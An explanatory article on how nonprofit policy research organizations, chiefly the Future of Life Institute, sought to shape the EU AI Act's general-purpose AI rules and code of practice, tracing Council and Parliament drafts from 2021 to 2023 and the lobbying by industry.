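# Policy research organizations in the drafting of the EU AI Act and its code of practice

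## The law, the procedure and the organizations

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is a European Union regulation that sets rules for AI products and models on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its text concerns AI systems with a particular use, such as grading exams or screening job applicants. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies build into their own products. A companion code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how the developers of these models can comply.

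A small number of nonprofit policy research organizations tried to influence both the AI Act and its code of practice. The six most prominent are the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, SaferAI, Interface, the Centre for Future Generations and Pour Demain. None of them has a vote in EU lawmaking. They write papers, propose wording, answer consultations and talk to officials, as do the technology companies, trade associations and other civil society groups they compete with.

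### How an EU law is made

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments. The two have equal power over the text and must approve identical wording. They have up to three readings to do so, but according to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, they adopt more than 85% of laws by the start of the second reading.

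In Parliament, the committee responsible for the subject receives the proposal and appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's report and leads work on the proposal until the procedure ends. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur, who coordinates the group's amendments and represents it in later negotiations. In the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the technical detail, while Coreper, a committee of the member states' ambassadors, handles the politically sensitive points. The governments often agree on a "general approach" before Parliament votes, which gives members an idea of the Council's likely position.

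Parliament and the Council usually reconcile their versions in trilogues, closed negotiations that also include the Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, but they have become the normal way to finish a law. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 such meetings in the 2019–2024 term, when the institutions concluded only 118 of 415 files without one. The negotiators work from a four-column document, with a column for each institution's position and a fourth for the provisional compromise. Staff of the three institutions deal with most technical points in separate meetings. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing what the negotiators discuss. Its team must report back to the committee after each round, but in Case T-540/15 the EU's court found that these reports did not make up for the lack of transparency,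 because detailed and uniform minutes were missing. Parliament's plenary can in principle still amend a deal, but doing so reopens the negotiation with the Council.

Outside groups have no seat in these meetings, but they can try to influence the text at particular stages. Before proposing a law, the Commission runs public consultations, which anyone can answer, and convenes expert groups of specialists and officials to advise it. At the committee stage in Parliament, a group can send members amendments written in legal language, and members who agree can table them under their own names. In the Council, a group can send a paper to a national ministry, whose officials instruct the experts in the working party. New ideas are harder to introduce once trilogues begin, because the negotiators argue mainly over wording already in the Commission's, Parliament's or Council's text. A group whose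 proposal appears in none of these texts needs an ally in the negotiations.

These routes differ in how much public evidence they leave, which matters for any later claim of influence. Consultation replies and tabled amendments are normally public, although an amendment carries the name of the member who tabled it, not of whoever drafted it. Papers for ministries and conversations during trilogues often become known only if somebody publishes or leaks them.

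### The duties for general-purpose models

The Act divides GPAI models into two tiers, a structure that the institutions negotiated in 2023. The lower tier covers every provider, meaning a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text from July 2026, lists four duties for all of them:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and to give it to the authorities on request;
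- to supply companies that build on the model with enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the unit of the Commission that enforces the GPAI rules.

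The first two duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses systemic risk.

What counts as a GPAI model is partly a matter of judgment. Farrell and Emborg (2025), policy researchers at Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, explain that the Commission's guidelines treat training that took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations performed in training, only as an indication that a model is GPAI. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only sharpen images falls outside the definition because its range of tasks is too narrow. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, is therefore too strict in defining a GPAI model as one whose training took more than 10^23 FLOP.

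The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. The Act's definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, ties this risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models and requires a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where that harm can spread at scale. This definition is broad enough that it could cover the concerns of both a group worried about engineered pandemics and a group worried about discrimination.

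A model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, as assessed by technical measures such as benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicative figure for GPAI models in general. Under Recital 112, in the copy kept by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will. The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that, despite the computation used, its model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced ones. In August 2025 Farrell and Emborg gave an estimate of 11 providers worldwide with models above the threshold.

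The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, which supplements or amends parts of a law without a full new procedure. Recital 111 of the Act gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Under the same recital, the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society, so outside groups can still try to influence the threshold long after the Act's adoption.

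*Article 55* adds four duties for providers in the upper tier. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. These provisions are brief, and CSET points out that the instruction to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks gives a company little idea of what to do in practice.

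The Commission can fine providers that breach the GPAI rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

### What "voluntary" means for the code

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice to fill in this detail. According to Holistic AI's copy of *Article 56*, the AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society organisations, industry, academia and independent experts "may support the process". If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could instead write common rules by implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts with the oversight of the member states.

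The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, and published their final text on 10 July 2025. Farrell and Emborg count 12 commitments in it: one on transparency, one on copyright, and ten on safety and security. The safety and security commitments apply only to providers of models with systemic risk.

No company has to sign the code, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider whether it signs or not. A signatory may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Farrell and Emborg did not expect one before August 2027. A company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission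 lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Signing the code does not give a company a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that it complies with the Act. Article 53 reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, so CSET overstated the code's protection when it wrote in July 2025 that the code offers one. According to Farrell and Emborg, the Commission promises in its guidelines to focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, and says it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

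The code can also affect providers that don't sign it. CSET expected it to indicate the depth and rigor that regulators would look for in any alternative, which explains why companies and policy groups fought over the wording of a voluntary document.

As adopted in 2024, Article 56 allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, according to the copy published by the Future of Life Institute. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council removed that option in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the AI part of a package of amendments to EU digital law. They also moved the assessment of codes from the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The amendments left the threshold and duties in Articles 51 to 55 unchanged.

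### Timeline, April 2021 to August 2026

The dates of the legislative steps from December 2022 to May 2024 come from European Sources Online, a documentation service on EU affairs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement in trilogue |
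| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the agreement |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 30 September 2024 | Drafting of the code opens with an online plenary of nearly a thousand participants |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline for the code passes without a final text |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 2 August 2025 | The GPAI duties begin to apply |
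| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign its AI part, which enters into force later that month |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the GPAI duties begin |

Companies had a one-year grace period, between the start of the duties and the start of enforcement, to work with the AI Office. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, they have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

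### The organizations

The six groups differ in age, origin and breadth of interest.

| Group | Seat | Founded | Earlier name | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | United States | 2014 | – | Large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all AI |
| The Future Society | United States | 2014 | – | Governance of advanced AI |
| SaferAI | France | Early 2020s | – | Risk management for advanced AI models |
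| Interface | Germany | 2008 | Stiftung Neue Verantwortung | European technology policy, including AI and cybersecurity |
| Centre for Future Generations | Belgium | Early 2020s | International Center for Future Generations | Governance of emerging technologies, including AI, neurotechnology and climate intervention |
| Pour Demain | Switzerland | Early 2020s | – | Swiss and EU policy on advanced AI |

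The Future of Life Institute describes itself as the oldest and largest nonprofit working for the responsible development of AI. It runs the website where Farrell and Emborg published their explainer, and a newsletter on the Act that it says has more than 50,000 subscribers. Some of the most accessible guidance on the law therefore comes from organizations that campaigned over its content.

Most of the six are safety-focused groups, concerned mainly with large-scale harm from the most capable models. The label fits SaferAI closely but Interface only loosely, because Interface covers a wider range of subjects. *The EU AI Act*, a 2024 assessment of the final Act by the Centre for Future Generations, illustrates the safety-focused outlook. The Centre called the computation threshold imperfect but the best classification method available. Its main complaint was that companies would test their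 own models and report on their own precautions, with the AI Office stepping in only afterwards. It wanted mandatory external evaluation (testing by assessors independent of the provider) both before development and before release.

Rights-focused groups, such as Access Now and the network European Digital Rights, are mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy, free expression, the protection of children and other fundamental rights issues. They often want strict rules too, but for harms that AI systems already cause, and they may see little benefit in a rule that covers only a handful of very large models.

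Lobbying watchdogs such as Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl study who meets officials, how often and with what funding. They are a main source on corporate access to the drafting of the Act and the code, but they also campaign against corporate influence, and their findings reflect that position.

Industry associations such as DigitalEurope and the Computer & Communications Industry Association represent member companies, which generally also lobby on their own behalf. A large model provider can therefore take part in the same debate under its own name, through one or more associations and, in the drafting of the code, as one of the companies to which the rules would apply.

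## How general-purpose AI entered the bill, 2020–2022

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. It sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, including hiring, education and border control. The provider of a high-risk system would have to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before putting it on the market. Most other software would face light duties or none. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns 2023), a report for the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, puts the share of AI systems in the high-risk group at an estimated 10 to 15 per cent.

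The proposal classified a system as high-risk according to its "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. That test works for a program that does one job, but works badly for a language model that a company sells without naming a use. One customer might build a translation service on the model, another an ad generator, and another a program that ranks job applications. Only the ranking program would be high-risk, and the firm selling it would have to check the data for bias, document how the system works and arrange for human oversight. The model's developer has named no purpose, so it would have nothing to assess. Yet if the program marks down applicants with foreign names, the cause may be the model's training data, which the firm selling the program has probably never seen.

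Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, point out that a general-purpose AI system has no specific purpose by which a regulator could assign it to a risk category. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The Commission did not at first regard this as a gap. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, it considered a definition unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated".

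The 2021 and 2022 drafts refer to "general purpose AI systems" because they predate the Act's distinction between a model and the systems built on it. They also call any company that puts an AI system on the market a "provider", so the dispute was partly about whether that term should apply to the original developer or to the firm that adapted its product.

### The Future of Life Institute's first proposals

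The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was among the first groups to raise the problem. It had commented on the Commission's 2020 white paper, which set out options for an AI law, and opened a Brussels office in mid-2021. Its response to the proposed law, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), is dated 4 August. Mark Brakel, a former diplomat who had joined FLI that May, submitted it to the Commission.

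FLI's starting point was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. The *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* said that future systems would be "even more generalised", so the law should require a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. The *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Eryk, 2021) gave an example. The proposal would regulate an AI system when it assessed students' performance, but not when it made biased recommendations in educational materials.

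FLI's other recommendations, ten in all, went well beyond this subject and included a wider ban on manipulative AI and attention to harms that affect society even when each individual hardly notices them.

Like FLI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge advised the Commission to consider how to identify and regulate high-risk uses of general purpose systems. The Future Society also followed the Act in these years, but its detailed scheme for general-purpose models came only in 2023.

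### Article 52a

Slovenia was in charge of drafting the governments' common text in the second half of 2021 because it held the rotating presidency of the Council. On 29 November it circulated a partial compromise with a new Article 52a, the bill's first provision on general purpose AI systems. The Council scheduled its working party on telecommunications to discuss the compromise the next day (Council of the EU, 2021).

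The article settled the question of purpose in the developers' favour. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records that the accompanying recital said these systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling one would therefore not trigger any of the Act's requirements, whether or not the software was open source. Anyone who then used the system for a high-risk purpose under their own name, or built it into a high-risk product, would become the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

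In the hiring example, Article 52a relieved the developer of the language model of responsibility and left it all with the firm that had the ranking program. This mainly confirmed what the Commission's text already implied, but it also ruled out the argument that a developer should have foreseen such a use. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* described the change as excluding all general purpose systems from the Act. This slightly overstates the change, because high-risk products built on such systems stayed in scope.

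Article 52a did the opposite of what FLI had asked for in August. FLI and CSER may have helped draw attention to the subject, but Slovenia's approach did not come from them. But the article gave outside groups a provision to criticize and gave members of the Council and Parliament a named category to amend.

### FLI's counter-proposal

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded by proposing four articles in legal language, each with a justification. It published them in March 2022 in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, and again in May in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, a shorter paper solely about general-purpose AI.

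Article 3 would define a general purpose AI system as one "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as image recognition or translation, and able to have "multiple intended and unintended purposes". FLI explained this with two image recognition systems that each have a single purpose, one finding signs of skin cancer and the other finding potholes in roads. A system that can do both has two quite different purposes, and a general purpose system may have many more. The definition depended on the range of things a system could do, whatever its developer planned for it.

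This definition was broad. Mozilla (2022), the maker of the Firefox browser, observed in a November brief that the debate focused on models at the frontier of research, such as GPT-3, but the proposed definitions would also cover many ordinary cloud services, such as those that detect objects in images. Mozilla thought the proposals under discussion could leave smaller companies with the burden of compliance while relieving the original providers of some of the work, but it did not conclude that lawmakers should drop the subject.

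Article 4a listed what developers would have to do:

- meet the requirements of Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full;
- meet the other requirements for high-risk systems "to the fullest extent possible";
- assess reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- give users and other companies in the supply chain instructions and safety information;
- check regularly for new risks, including those that emerge from novel uses;
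- register the system in the EU's public database.

With the qualification in the second item, FLI conceded to industry that a developer without a particular use in mind cannot fully comply with rules on, for example, human oversight. It still argued for placing duties on developers, because one flaw in their systems can spread into many products. Researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias in a general purpose system, and FLI warned that such a bias might pass into news articles, teaching materials and chatbots before the small firms using the system noticed it. European companies building on mainly American systems could not see the full risks themselves.

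Under Article 4b, every general purpose system would need a conformity assessment "with the involvement of a notified body" before it reached the market. A notified body is an outside organization that a government has authorized to check products. This requirement was stricter than the Commission's plan for most high-risk systems, whose providers could do their own assessments. FLI argued that a single assessment at the source would save effort for the hundreds of companies further down the supply chain.

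Article 4c dealt with responsibility. A company that adapted a general purpose system in one of the ways listed in Article 28, such as changing its purpose or modifying it substantially, would become "one of the providers". FLI's explanation makes clear that the developer should also remain a provider, but the article's second sentence makes the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply". A developer's lawyer could read that as releasing the developer as soon as a customer changed the system. Such a change did release the original provider under the Commission's proposal, so FLI could have lost much of what it wanted through this slip.

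FLI credited ALLAI, a Dutch organization for responsible AI, for part of its reasoning. ALLAI had warned that the exclusion would push compliance onto downstream companies, many of them too small to manage it. ALLAI (2023) also answered the objection that developers cannot know how customers will use their systems. It argued that developers can apply the concept of "reasonably foreseeable use", which already exists in product safety law, and should classify a system accordingly if they can reasonably foresee that it will become part of a high-risk one.

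These arguments also suited rights-focused groups. In June 2022 Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Risto Uuk of FLI argued in a joint opinion piece, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof...*, that the Council's new article still failed to address the harms that such systems cause.

### The French and Czech texts

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022. Its draft of Articles 40 to 52 moved Article 52a to Article 4a and noted that the article was still under review (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). Member states discussed the draft on 22 February (Agence Europe, *French Presidency of EU Council wants to strengthen role of European Artificial Intelligence Committee*).

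On 13 May the French presidency abandoned the Slovenian approach and proposed replacing the old article with three new ones, Articles 4a to 4c, for general purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reproduces the new recital, which called for "proportionate and tailored requirements" and "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". Developers would have to cooperate, as appropriate, with the companies that built on their systems.

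The duties covered risk management, data governance, technical documentation, information for users, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, an industry statement opposing them. The developer would carry out the conformity assessment itself, a procedure the law calls internal control. When the governments discussed the text on 17 May, some welcomed the change, while others held that general purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation", according to minutes that Schyns obtained.

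The Czech presidency, which took over in July, sought a text that both camps could accept. It circulated a third compromise on 23 September and a fourth on 19 October. The September version set out a role for the Commission in adjusting the requirements to the characteristics of general purpose systems, as Agence Europe reported at the time in *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action on artificial intelligence systems*.

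Civil society groups addressed general-purpose AI in a joint letter in October 2022, when the Council had little time left to change its position. The Future of Life Institute's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* lists the letter among its key documents on the law.

Ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December. It kept the principle that developers of general purpose systems could have duties of their own, but left the Commission to define them later in an implementing act that would adapt the high-risk requirements to these systems, following a consultation and an impact assessment. A developer would be exempt if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses, provided that it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) opposed this exemption the following summer.

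### The industry case

Large technology companies had objected to the French text from the start, and to the idea behind it earlier. In April 2022 Marian Croak, a vice president of Google, told a Politico conference that general purpose models should not have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. Google sponsored the event, and Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, two of the members of Parliament working on the Act, spoke at it or attended. In a paper for the Commission dated 11 July, which Schyns obtained through a freedom of information request, Google wrote that general purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

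Microsoft went further that autumn in an open letter to the Czech presidency. As Schyns quotes it, Microsoft saw "no need" for a separate section of the law on general purpose AI. It reasoned that a company could not comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing what a general purpose tool would be used for.

This position rests on a serious argument about responsibility. Much of the risk of an AI system arises from its setting, which the developer of a general model does not choose. In the hiring example, good data must represent the people who apply for a particular kind of job in a particular country. Human oversight depends on who reads the rankings and whether that person may overrule them. An accuracy figure means little until somebody has decided what the system should be accurate at. The firm that sells the ranking program can answer these questions or ask the employer.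 The model's developer would have to guess the answers for every high-risk use a customer might think of, or prohibit such uses, which would deprive a school or hospital of a useful tool. Rules tied to the choice of use would also spare the many harmless applications. BSA, a software trade association, stressed that companies use general purpose AI "mainly in low-risk cases".

The argument is convincing for duties that depend on the setting, but much weaker for those that depend on how the developer built the model. A firm that rents access to a model cannot document training data it has never seen, repair a bias inside the model or protect the developer's servers. DigitalEurope, another trade association, wanted companies to be free to divide the responsibilities by contract, but a small firm has little power to demand information from Google or Microsoft. The industry case therefore supports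 dividing the duties between developer and downstream company, but not Microsoft's conclusion that the Act could do without a section on the subject, which would leave the downstream company with duties that only the developer could perform.

Trade associations and the US government made similar points. In September 2022 BSA and other associations published a joint statement calling the French text "a fundamental departure" from the Act's original objective. The same month the United States sent the Czech presidency an unofficial paper warning that risk management duties for all general purpose providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible".

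BSA presented its campaign as a defence of small companies too, but some small-business representatives disagreed. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in his network to sign BSA's letter. The alliance advised them not to sign because it saw no benefit for small firms. Allied for Startups signed the letter. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, though it says it forms its positions in consultation with its member startup associations.

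### Influence in 2022: two accounts

According to a summary on the Armenian news site NEWS.am, Politico reported in November 2022 that FLI, with a three-person Brussels team, had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act over the previous year, and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. Kai Zenner, who advised Voss on digital policy, called the group "rather pragmatic" and credited it with legal and technical expertise, but found it "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". The article also mentioned Elon Musk's backing as a possible liability for the group.

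Some people, unnamed in the summary of Politico's reporting, worried that FLI's interest in unlikely threats could distract lawmakers from more pressing problems. The concern is understandable because FLI's stated aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction, but its proposals on general purpose AI offer little support for it. Their examples are religious bias, leaks of personal data, extremist content, a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide, and costs for small companies. Rights-focused or consumer groups also cared about nearly all of these problems. Brakel, too, told Politico about harms that had already happened, such as plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and presented them as early forms of failures that could become worse. Even so, a lawmaker could have accepted all four of FLI's articles without believing in extinction risk.

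Schyns reached almost the opposite conclusion about who had won, calling the postponement of the rules "a win for Big Tech" in February 2023. Her evidence that companies applied pressure is solid, since much of it comes from their own papers and from official minutes, but her evidence that the pressure had an effect is weaker. She acknowledges that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish how the lobbying worked, and she infers its success largely from the outcome.

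Her meeting figures cover only Parliament, where members record at least some of their contacts. By mid-January 2023 they had reported 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 different lobbyists. Industry and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of the meetings, and academics, research institutes and civil society together for about a quarter. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by the consumer organization BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. FLI was not in the top ten. The figures include meetings on all AI topics, so they do not show how many concerned general purpose systems. They also leave out the Council, whose diplomats do not have to declare such meetings.

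Comparing the outcome with what each side had requested helps reconcile the two accounts. The Council's text included a section on general purpose AI, which Microsoft had opposed, but not the immediate duties or outside checks that FLI wanted. The Council dropped the companies' exemption between November 2021 and May 2022. Companies did better between May and December 2022, when the Council turned a list of requirements into a task for the Commission.

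### How much of FLI's wording the Council adopted

FLI published its articles two months before the French presidency brought general purpose systems into scope, so they could have influenced that decision. But some apparent traces of FLI's drafting came from the Council itself. The French presidency had already moved the Slovenian article to 4a before FLI's March paper. FLI also copied the list of functions in its definition, from image recognition to translation, almost word for word from the Slovenian recital, and later Council texts drew on the same list.

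The differences are more informative.

| Subject | FLI, March 2022 | Council texts, May to December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a general purpose system | What the system is able to do | What the provider intends it to do |
| Systems with duties | All general purpose systems | Those that may serve as high-risk systems or as parts of them |
| Requirements | Article 15 in full, the others as far as possible | A selection in May; by December, requirements for the Commission to adapt later |
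| Conformity assessment | With an outside body | By the provider itself |
| Support for downstream companies | Instructions and safety information | Cooperation to help them comply |
| Excluding high-risk uses | No exemption | An exemption, if the exclusion is in good faith |

The difference from FLI's proposal is clearest in the definition. The Slovenian recital and FLI both referred to systems "able to perform" general functions. The French presidency changed this to systems "intended by the provider to perform" them, which restored the test of developer intention that FLI had tried to remove. It also dropped FLI's phrase about "unintended purposes".

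The Council and FLI did agree that a developer should carry part of the responsibility and help the companies that depend on it. This view was central to FLI's case, but also to ALLAI's, and some governments favoured it. Voss had proposed a version of it in Parliament before FLI's March paper, as FLI itself pointed out. The requirements that appear in both FLI's articles and the French text, such as robustness and documentation, come from the Commission's original chapter on high-risk systems, so the overlap does not prove that the French text borrowed from FLI either. FLI probably helped make the exclusion of developers harder to defend, but the wording that replaced it was mostly the Council's own.

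OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers adopted their position. ChatGPT made general-purpose AI familiar to the public, and Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The Council had finished its text just before the release, but Parliament had not yet agreed on its own.

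## Parliament's foundation model amendments, 2023

ChatGPT reached the public while Parliament was still negotiating its version of the AI Act, and Gstrein and colleagues recount that its popularity surprised legislators. Members already had general-purpose AI on their agenda because Axel Voss and others had proposed rules for it in 2022. The Council had written about "general purpose AI systems" that might become part of a high-risk product, but Parliament created a separate category, the foundation model, and gave its developers their own duties in a new Article 28b.

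Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, describes the article in *A law for foundation models* (2023) as "a first brainstorming at the end of the political negotiations". Parliament's working draft of 14 April, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), already contains most of the duties and marks changes from an earlier version. The news site Euractiv had reported on the new category by 24 April, according to IAPP's *AI Act sets rules for 'foundational,' 'general purpose' AI models* (2023). Parliament's committees for the internal market and civil liberties approved a compromise text on 11 May, according to the law firm Goodwin's *EU AI Act* (2023).

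The plenary adopted the amendments on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The vote settled Parliament's position for the trilogues.

### Which models Article 28b covered

Parliament defined a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It defined a general purpose AI system as one that people could use in many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". The law firm Fieldfisher reproduces both definitions. Under them, GPT-3.5 would be a foundation model, and ChatGPT, the application OpenAI built on it, would be a general purpose AI system. The April draft had called a foundation model an "AI system". The change to "AI model" separated the trained model from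 the products built with it, and the final Act keeps this distinction.

In recital 60g, part of the law's explanatory preamble, the European Parliament excluded models developed for a limited set of applications, reasoning that they are easier to interpret and therefore more predictable. Otherwise the article applied whether the provider distributed the model as a standalone product, as part of another product, as an online service or under an open-source licence.

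The article also applied to models of any size, so a small start-up with a modest language model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. Zenner considers this scope the article's biggest problem. He explains that Parliament stayed close to a Stanford University definition because it had no better alternative, and that nobody had yet established criteria for identifying the most capable models.

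The April draft did include a computing threshold, but crossing it would have brought a model to the AI Office's attention without adding to its provider's duties. The draft defined "large training runs" as those that need computing resources "above a very high threshold". The AI Office, which Parliament wanted to set up as an independent EU body, would have issued guidelines on where that threshold lay and kept a record of known large training runs.

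Zenner feared that uniform duties would strengthen the market leaders, which could afford to comply. He wanted to limit Article 28b to "systemic foundation models", which the Commission would designate much as it designates very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Possible indicators included the computation used in training, the money invested and the number of downloads. By contrast, Gebru, Hanna and other AI researchers, whose April 2023 brief is discussed below, thought the law should also cover more mundane models, such as statistical models that a hospital could adapt to predict health risks or a welfare office to allocate benefits.

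### The duties

Providers had to meet the article's requirements before they put a model on the market.

**Risk identification and mitigation.** Providers had to identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They had to reduce these risks through design and testing, and document any they could not remove. Zenner gives the example of GPT-4. OpenAI knew that the model's training data was skewed towards English, the language of more than 60% of websites, so it would have had to deal with the inaccuracy and discrimination that could result.

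**Data governance.** Providers could use only datasets they had appropriately checked, especially for suitable sources and possible biases. In the hiring example from the previous section, the model's developer would have had to look for biases in data that the firm selling the ranking program cannot see.

Throughout its life cycle, a foundation model had to achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity. Parliament left the meaning of "appropriate" largely to future standards and benchmarks. It did not require an outside audit, which FLI had proposed in 2022. In recital 60h, Parliament explained that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and auditing methods were immature.

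Once applicable standards existed, providers had to use them to reduce energy consumption, resource use and waste. They also had to design models so that operators could measure and log this consumption. Parliament explained in its recitals on AI systems in general that such records would give the Commission a baseline for deciding whether further regulation was necessary.

The amendments required foundation model providers to write "extensive" technical documentation and intelligible instructions for the companies building on their models, and to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Microsoft (2023) supported this duty in its recommendations for the trilogues that September, but wanted "appropriate" documentation instead of "extensive". The company had opposed any section on general purpose AI in 2022.

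Providers would have to set up a quality management system and enter each model in a public EU database. The entry would cover the model's data sources, capabilities, limitations, known risks and test results, and the computing power and time used to train it.

Parliament's amendments also required providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, to disclose that AI had generated the content, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. The final Act keeps the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" but extends the requirement to all training content and to every GPAI model.

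Parliament softened several of these provisions between April and June. The April draft required model evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts", whereas the adopted text mentioned their involvement only as an example of an appropriate method. The draft also obliged providers to run "know your business customer" checks. Before letting a company use a model, they would have had to obtain its contact details, a copy of an identity document and a declaration that it would comply with EU law. The adopted article dropped these checks. Parliament also moved a duty to support customers for as long as they used a model through an online service into a recital, which has no binding force of its own. However, it added the energy duty, which was not in the April draft.

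### Where the ideas came from

The best-documented outside contribution is the definition of a foundation model. Zenner, who advised one of the negotiators and so was in a position to know, attributes it to Stanford. The origin of the duties in Article 28b is harder to establish. The April draft gives the numbers of the members' amendments behind several passages of Article 28, which deals with responsibilities along the supply chain, but gives none for Article 28b. This fits Zenner's account of late drafting, but it also removes the usual way of tracing a provision to the member who proposed it.

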